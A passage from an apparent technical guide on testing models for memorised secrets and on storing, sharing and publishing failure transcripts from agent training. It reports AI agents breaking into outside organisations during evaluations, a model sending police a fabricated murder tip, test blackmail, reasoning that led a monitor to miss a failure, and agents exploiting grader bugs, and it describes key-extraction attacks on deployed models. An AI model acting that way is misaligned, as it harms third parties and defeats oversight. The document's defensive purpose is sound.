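| 5,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No sign of memorisation |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 13.3 | Memorised as text to avoid |

An agent that has learned to leave all credentials alone still passes the test, because all keys become less likely by a similar amount and the canary's rank among them stays ordinary.

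There is a precedent in unlearning, where Lee and colleagues treat a difference in either direction between removed and unseen text as a leak.

Nobody seems to have published a canary test for punished text, so the following design is a proposal:

1. The engineer generates 400 fake deployment keys in the real format. She picks 200 at random to plant and keeps the other 200 out of training as controls.
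2. She puts the planted keys into failure transcripts that receive the lowest reward. Some keys appear once and others ten or a hundred times, to match how often real keys recur.
3. She trains a trial model in exactly the way she plans to train the real one.
4. She ranks every planted key and every control among random keys, using the text that comes just before the key in a transcript.
5. She counts how many planted keys and how many controls fall in the top or bottom 1% of their lists.

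By chance alone, about four of the 200 planted keys would fall in those two bands, and ten or more would do so in fewer than one test in a hundred. About four of the controls should fall there too. If they don't, the test itself probably has a fault. Comparing average ranks isn't enough, because the average could look normal if training raised some keys and lowered others.

### Matching the canaries to the real transcripts

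The result depends heavily on whether the model could read the canary before it had to write it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on bank customers' queries. Each canary contained a four-digit reference code that the model had to include in its answer. In some runs the code was also in the query, and in others the query had "[redacted]" in its place. The researchers then hid the code and measured exposure.

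For the model that could read the code during training, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after the code had appeared 64 times. For the model that couldn't, it reached the maximum of 13.3 within 16 appearances. The first model had learned to copy the code from the query, and when the researchers put a different code there, it copied that one every time.

This is good evidence that an agent can type a key it has just read without memorising it, although the experiment trained the model to write the codes rather than punishing it for writing them. It also supports the earlier warning about shortened transcripts. If all the engineer's canary transcripts include the settings file but some of her real ones don't, the trial model could pass the test while the real model memorises keys from the shortened transcripts.

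Encoded keys are also worth testing, because an agent that decodes a key before using it could memorise more of it than one that copies it directly. In a similar test with screenshots, Schwarzschild and colleagues reversed the code in each image and shifted its letters and digits by four places, so the model had to undo both changes to get the right answer. After four appearances, the median exposure was 8.8, compared with 14.3, the maximum in that test, when the image showed no code.

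Exposure also depends on when a canary appears in training, but the direction of the effect varied with the learning rate. With a constant learning rate, canaries that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.7 if they appeared in the first fifth of training and 13.3 if they appeared in the last fifth. When the learning rate fell during training, the figures were 8.8 and 1.3. How often other canaries appear can also affect the result. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when all the canaries appeared that often, but 13.3 when some appeared more often. Planting many heavily repeated canaries could therefore make rare ones look more exposed than they would be in the real training run.

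The choice of score can also mislead a developer about whether a model has kept a secret. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) taught a model a set of canaries, then fine-tuned it on unrelated data and tracked its average loss on the first 20 tokens of each answer. In one case this average hardly changed, yet the share of canaries the model recited correctly on the first attempt fell from 100% to 88%. The change was in the last token of the secret, which the average left out. The model could still produce 58 of the 60 canaries within 16 attempts. In another case the average did change, but about 99% of the change came from the ordinary words before the secret. The researchers recommend scoring the whole secret separately, comparing it with decoys and allowing several attempts.

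### Changed prompts and further training

A test using only the original prompts would have missed the negative knowledge Roger found, because it appeared after a different prefix. So the engineer should also rank the planted keys in other contexts, such as a blank settings file, a page of documentation or a request for an example key.

She should then train copies of the trial model further and test them again. She could train one copy to write half of the planted keys, as in the third phase of Roger's experiment, and check whether the other half became more likely than the controls. A bad result would suggest that later training could expose the keys, but it wouldn't show that somebody could extract them from the model as it stood.

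The developer should also test another copy after putting it through whatever ordinary training comes next. Zhang and Mireshghallah showed that reinforcement learning on harmless facts can make memorised email addresses easier to extract. Checking refusals would not have revealed this, because DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.78% of requests for an address both before and after the training. But when they asked it to list any Enron addresses it could, the number of real ones rose from 50 to 83.

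Fan and colleagues found no such recovery in 102 runs of fine-tuning on data without the canaries. But in many of those runs the model could already recite every canary, so there was nothing to recover, and the result is a weak reason to skip the second test.

### How much reassurance does a pass give?

If the engineer plants 200 keys and can't extract any of them, she can be 95% confident that the true extraction rate is below about 1.5%. With 1,000 real secrets in the transcripts, up to 15 could be extractable. This estimate assumes the real secrets resemble the planted keys, which is doubtful for a password somebody made up or a customer's medical history.

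A test that checks only for exact matches will also miss output that gets one character of the key wrong. There are only 560 ways to change a single character of a 16-character key, so an attacker with such a near miss could try them all. The engineer should therefore count near misses as failures.

A model can also pass a test for strings and still have learned something specific from the transcripts. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) asked whether an outsider could tell that a company had used private documents in reinforcement learning. They trained 100 models on each of two tasks, half of them with the documents. Testing for random strings planted in the documents barely distinguished the two groups, scoring 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. They then put a rare marker in some documents and gave better feedback to answers that used a distinctive pattern when the marker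 was present. Testing whether the marker triggered the pattern raised the score to 0.76.

The final model kept only 17 to 23% of the reward model's habit, so a developer should test the reward model separately. The test also needs enough planted examples, since the signal disappeared when they made up less than 0.1% of the data.

Other evidence also points to weak memorisation of strings after reinforcement learning. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning left a far stronger trace of which mathematics problems a model had trained on than reinforcement learning did, and that tests based on the probability of the text found little after reinforcement learning. This is reassuring for the deployment key but less so for the grader's bug, because an agent that has learned to avoid one kind of log file has acquired a habit that a test for strings could easily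 miss.

### Testing for a vulnerability

Two programs can share hardly any text and still do the same thing, so *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) tested for memorisation by running the code. A model received the opening of a function from its training data and wrote the rest. An AI coding agent then made up ten sets of inputs, ran the original function and the model's version on each, and compared the results, including error messages and any files the code had written.

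They counted a function as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

- The model's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Its text was not close to the original's.
- A reference model, usually an earlier checkpoint without that stage of training, failed to write a version that behaved the same way.

The last condition is the same safeguard that Pappu and colleagues used for code completion.

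Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the programming language. In one case the original contained fixed values for particular cities, and the model reproduced them in a completely restructured program. Comparing the text missed 92.2% of the functions that the researchers flagged by running the code, and 66.9% of the functions it did flag did not behave like the original. The rates may be slightly too high because the reference models also lacked other training data, so general skill could account for some of the difference.

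Running the code took between two and five minutes per function. It is faster to have a language model read both versions and judge whether they do the same thing. The best judge found 68% of the matches while wrongly flagging 1% of the non-matches, whereas text comparison found 26 to 29% at the same false-alarm rate. About 2% of the functions in this test were matches, so among 5,000 functions the judge would correctly flag about 67 and wrongly flag about 49. A developer could then run just those 116, which at two minutes each would take about four hours, instead of a week for all 5,000. The judge would miss about 31 matches.

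The engineer could adapt this idea to the grader's bug. Meeus and colleagues suggest "functional canaries" as future work, so this too is only a proposal. She would build 20 toy graders, each with a different invented flaw, and train the agent against failures on ten of them chosen at random. She would then give it new tasks with all 20 graders and ask it to review each grader for weaknesses. If it found the ten flaws from training much more often than the other ten, it would have learned about them from the punished transcripts.

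She should also check for avoidance here. If one flaw depends on a log file's name, she could set ordinary tasks where that name would be a natural choice and see whether the agent uses it less often than similar names. For the real bug, she would need to compare the agent with a version never trained on the transcript, because a capable agent might find the bug by itself. With just twenty graders, this test would detect only a strong effect.

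### What have people extracted from deployed models?

Hiding a model's output probabilities does not reliably protect a credential that the model will write. In September 2026, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues reported in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* that they had recovered access keys from three deployed models using only the text of the models' answers. Their examples include three keys from Qwen3-27B, two from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from GPT-Codex 5.3. They found every key in public code on GitHub, and strings that long are very unlikely to appear by chance. They didn't try the keys on live services, so it is unknown whether any still worked.

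The examples show that such leaks happen, but not how often. In a controlled test, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 keys from each of five companies. The better version of their attack recovered an average of 35 to 49 of each company's 100 keys, depending on the model, with results for individual companies ranging from 5 to 65. The fine-tuning trained these models to reproduce the keys, so the figures probably far overestimate the leak rate for keys that a model saw only in punished transcripts.

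Leaks to people who aren't looking for secrets seem to be much rarer. Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025), in *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, tested two releases of OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is public. They gave each release ten attempts at each of a set of ordinary programming and mathematics problems. The earlier release disclosed potentially sensitive data from its training set on 0.54% of the problems, and the later one on 0.1%. The data was email addresses and phone numbers, and neither release disclosed a secret key in this test.

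Deliberate attempts showed the opposite trend. Given ten tries per case, they succeeded in 2.41% of cases on the later release, 29% more often than on the earlier one. This may be partly because the later training data contained 69% more phone numbers. But it also had 65% fewer code samples containing secret keys, and the most effective kind of attempt still extracted keys at a higher rate than before. These figures rest on at most a few dozen successes per category, and Rabin and colleagues had to use different test cases for each release because the training data had changed. Even so, cleaner data evidently doesn't guarantee a safer model, so the engineer should repeat her tests for every release, even when the only change is a stricter filter.

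## How should failure transcripts be stored, shared and published?

A developer should let very few people open the original failure transcript, tell anyone it affects straight away, and give everyone else a cleaned copy. Publishing that copy can be worthwhile, but only after the owners have revoked the keys and fixed the flaws, because other developers may collect it and train on it. The best-documented case is Anthropic's handling of its four break-ins, which the company took months to find but acted on quickly once it had.

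### Finding the transcripts and telling the victims

Anthropic began its review on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It had found three incidents by the next day and sent notices on July 27. It couldn't immediately reach one of the three organisations, and the other two hadn't noticed the break-ins. The earliest incidents dated from April, so some owners may have gone three months without knowing they needed to change their credentials.

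The first search covered about 141,000 evaluation runs and relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. These included the fourth break-in. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while assembling files for an upcoming investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending ten minutes on each would need over 700 working years, so a developer has little choice but to use a model. The search found the four known incidents again, which is a useful check, but four cases are too few to estimate how many it missed. A reviewing model may also quote a password in its notes, which would then need protecting too.

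Similar delays have occurred at other companies and after milder failures. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report this, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). OpenAI took about a week after the escape to realise that its own testing was responsible. By then the victim had contacted the FBI, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

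Before the break-ins, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Faster detection probably protects credentials better than careful transcript storage does, because an owner who hears about a theft the same day can revoke the key before anyone else finds it. The developer should tell the owner exactly which credentials the model obtained. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected by the four incidents, but it doesn't say in its accounts when the owners revoked their keys.

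### Who may open the original?

In the running example, three people need the engineer's original transcript: the engineer, whoever manages the deployment key, and whoever is fixing the grader. The staff who run the training need only the cleaned copy.

Ordinary company storage isn't safe enough for the original transcripts. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic accidentally made close to 3,000 internal files public in March 2026, then leaked about 500,000 lines of source code days later. The company said the code leak included no sensitive customer data or credentials. From April it reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold customer data or model weights. Access to raw failure transcripts should be restricted in the same way, because a collection of them holds in one place the secrets that agents have already shown to be worth stealing.

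The training software shouldn't be able to read the originals either. A label saying "do not train on this" can fail. Anthropic works hard to keep its models' written reasoning out of the training signal, but misconfigured software let some runs train on it. A similar mistake could put the engineer's original transcript into training alongside the cleaned one.

Some secrets can be kept out of transcripts entirely. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards to keep their API keys outside the test environment so that the agent can't read them.

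### What do outside investigators need?

Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts from both during and outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. OpenAI's arrangement was much smaller. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days.

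METR argues that a thorough investigation also requires interviews with staff, the ability to run the models, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's own analysis supports this. In July it stressed that its newest model had stopped attacking once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic later reran the model many times from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. Anyone with only the original transcript would have seen a model that stops when it should. Anthropic also concluded that it had been wrong to rely only on what its models wrote when making such strong claims about what they believed.

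Attackers also target investigators. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and tried to reach its internal data in May through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but the attacks are still a good reason to let investigators read original transcripts on the developer's premises and take away only copies in which fake keys replace the real ones. Investigators may need to confirm that a key was real, but they rarely need its actual characters.

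The developer will usually want to remove some details from the investigators' public report. METR states in its report on the OpenAI incident that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. That assessment was about how much AI speeds up the company's research, not the break-ins. METR could reveal how much had been removed only because it had kept the right to do so, and any agreement about failure transcripts should include the same right.

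### Is it worth publishing a transcript?

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Removals made for these reasons affect readers differently. Removing a key hardly affects them. Removing the details of an unpatched flaw may make the model's behaviour hard to follow, but the developer can restore them once the flaw is patched. Removing commercially sensitive details of the training could permanently prevent outsiders from working out why the model misbehaved. The developer should therefore give the reason for each removal. For its public risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked the reviewers who saw the full text to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

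Anthropic promised a "lightly redacted" transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, and its later assessment links to one on GitHub and as a PDF. Neither document lists what the company removed. A passage Anthropic quotes from another incident replaces a service's name with the label SVC-1. Numbered labels like this let a reader follow one service through hundreds of actions without learning what it is, so they suit human readers better than they suit training.

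Publishing a transcript lets other researchers check the developer's interpretation and test their own monitors on a real failure. The Mythos 5 transcript is well suited to this because the model's reasoning led one of Anthropic's own monitors to conclude that nothing was wrong. But the victims never agreed to take part, and removing a company's name may not hide its identity from people who know its systems. A transcript that reveals an unpatched flaw should be withheld until the flaw is fixed, since anyone could exploit it. For most severe failures, a detailed public account with full access for investigators seems a better compromise than publishing every transcript.

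Publishing a redacted transcript also creates a risk if the developer has trained a model on the original. Suppose the engineer trains the agent on the unedited transcript, then publishes a copy with only the deployment key removed. An attacker could prompt the agent with the published text that comes just before the key, and the agent could complete it with the key. The engineer can avoid this by training only on the cleaned version. If she has already trained on the original, she should test the agent on the exact text she plans to publish.

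### How does published material get back into training?

Companies that train language models collect public text, so a transcript published on GitHub or a blog could easily end up in the training data of a model that the original developer doesn't control. In adversarial training, the engineer can give a bad episode a low reward and mask the tool output, but a developer who collects the same transcript from the web will probably do neither. Pretraining normally teaches a model to predict every token of a document, so the new model would learn to imitate the failure, including the key, the exploit and the agent's excuses for using them.

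The keys that Zhao, Jiang and colleagues extracted from deployed models were all in public code on GitHub, which suggests that models can leak credentials from published text. Public text may also affect behaviour. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic believes that Claude's blackmail in earlier tests originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving. Its explanation concerns a large body of writing, so it is little evidence about the effect of one transcript.

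Taking a transcript down may not help, because public datasets get copied. Khanmohammadi and colleagues searched for keys in ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, then published their annotated selection on GitHub and Hugging Face. If WildChat's maintainers deleted a conversation, it could survive in either place.

One precaution is a marker string, a long random code that the publisher puts in a document along with a request not to train on it. A developer who wants to comply searches the collected text for known codes and discards any document that contains one. People often call these codes canary strings, but they serve a different purpose from the planted secrets used to measure memorisation. The best-known example is in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models.

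OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges that parts of BIG-bench were inadvertently mixed into GPT-4's training data despite the marker, so the company left the benchmark out of its reported results. The case shows that a marker can fail even when a developer doesn't want to train on the material, though it is old and doesn't show how often developers respect markers now. If a model recites the marker's code, that isn't conclusive evidence of failure, because the model may have learned the code from a page that only discusses it.

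Markers can also get lost when somebody quotes part of a transcript or software splits a long one into pieces. Repeating the marker throughout the transcript helps. But a marker doesn't stop people who ignore it, and anyone looking for failure transcripts can search for it. Requiring readers to log in, or putting the transcript in an encrypted archive, is a stronger barrier to automatic collection, but working secrets still need to be removed from the text.

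### What does official guidance require?

Official guidance covers much of the storage problem but leaves open important questions about training. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends classifying data by sensitivity, restricting access, encrypting it, recording where it came from and erasing storage securely. It is voluntary, and much of it concerns attackers who tamper with training data. It also advises giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. If that principle extended to training data, a model trained on a transcript containing a live key would need as much protection as the transcript, and the developer couldn't release the model until somebody revoked the key.

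Vulnerabilities have their own disclosure rules. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. The US standards agency NIST published recommendations in 2023 on how federal agencies should receive and handle such reports. Under its own policy, the US cybersecurity agency CISA may publish a flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact a maker that doesn't respond. The EU's NIS2 directive requires each member state to appoint a coordinator for disclosures.

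The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further for companies that sell software or connected devices. Under reporting rules set to apply from September 2026, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. The Act's definition of active exploitation refers to a "malicious actor", and it is unclear whether that includes an agent trying to get a good test score. The engineer's grader would fall outside these rules if her company uses it only internally.

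None of these documents settles whether a developer may train on a transcript that describes a flaw while the product's maker is still working on a patch, or whether releasing the trained weights would count as disclosing the flaw. The cautious approach is to treat the weights as a copy of the transcript until tests or a patch give a reason not to.

### How long should the original be kept?

Deleting transcripts quickly limits what can leak, but it can also destroy evidence of a failure that nobody has noticed. If Anthropic had deleted every transcript after 180 days, the record of the Opus 4.6 break-in would have been gone before anyone found it, and the victim might never have known. Anthropic's accounts of the incidents don't give a retention period.

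The law pulls in both directions as well. The EU's data protection regulation allows a company to keep identifiable personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, while the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them. A fixed deadline fits neither very well. It makes more sense to search transcripts for failures before their normal deletion date, then tie the deletion of any that matter to events. For the engineer's transcript, the sequence might look like this:

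| Event | What the engineer does | Who can open the original |
|---|---|---|
| She discovers the failure | Has the key revoked, reports the bug and tells anyone affected | She, the key's manager and the grader's maintainer |
| She finishes the cleaned copy | Gives it to the training staff | The same three people |
| An outside investigation begins | Arranges for investigators to read the original on site | The same three people and the investigators |
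| Every user of the grader has the patch | Considers publishing the cleaned copy, with a marker string | The same people, until the investigation ends |
| The investigation ends and no legal duty to keep the original remains | Deletes the original, its backups and any notes that quote the key | Nobody |

She should record which training runs used the transcript and which version each one used. Without that record, nobody will know which models to test if somebody later finds a second secret in the cleaned copy.
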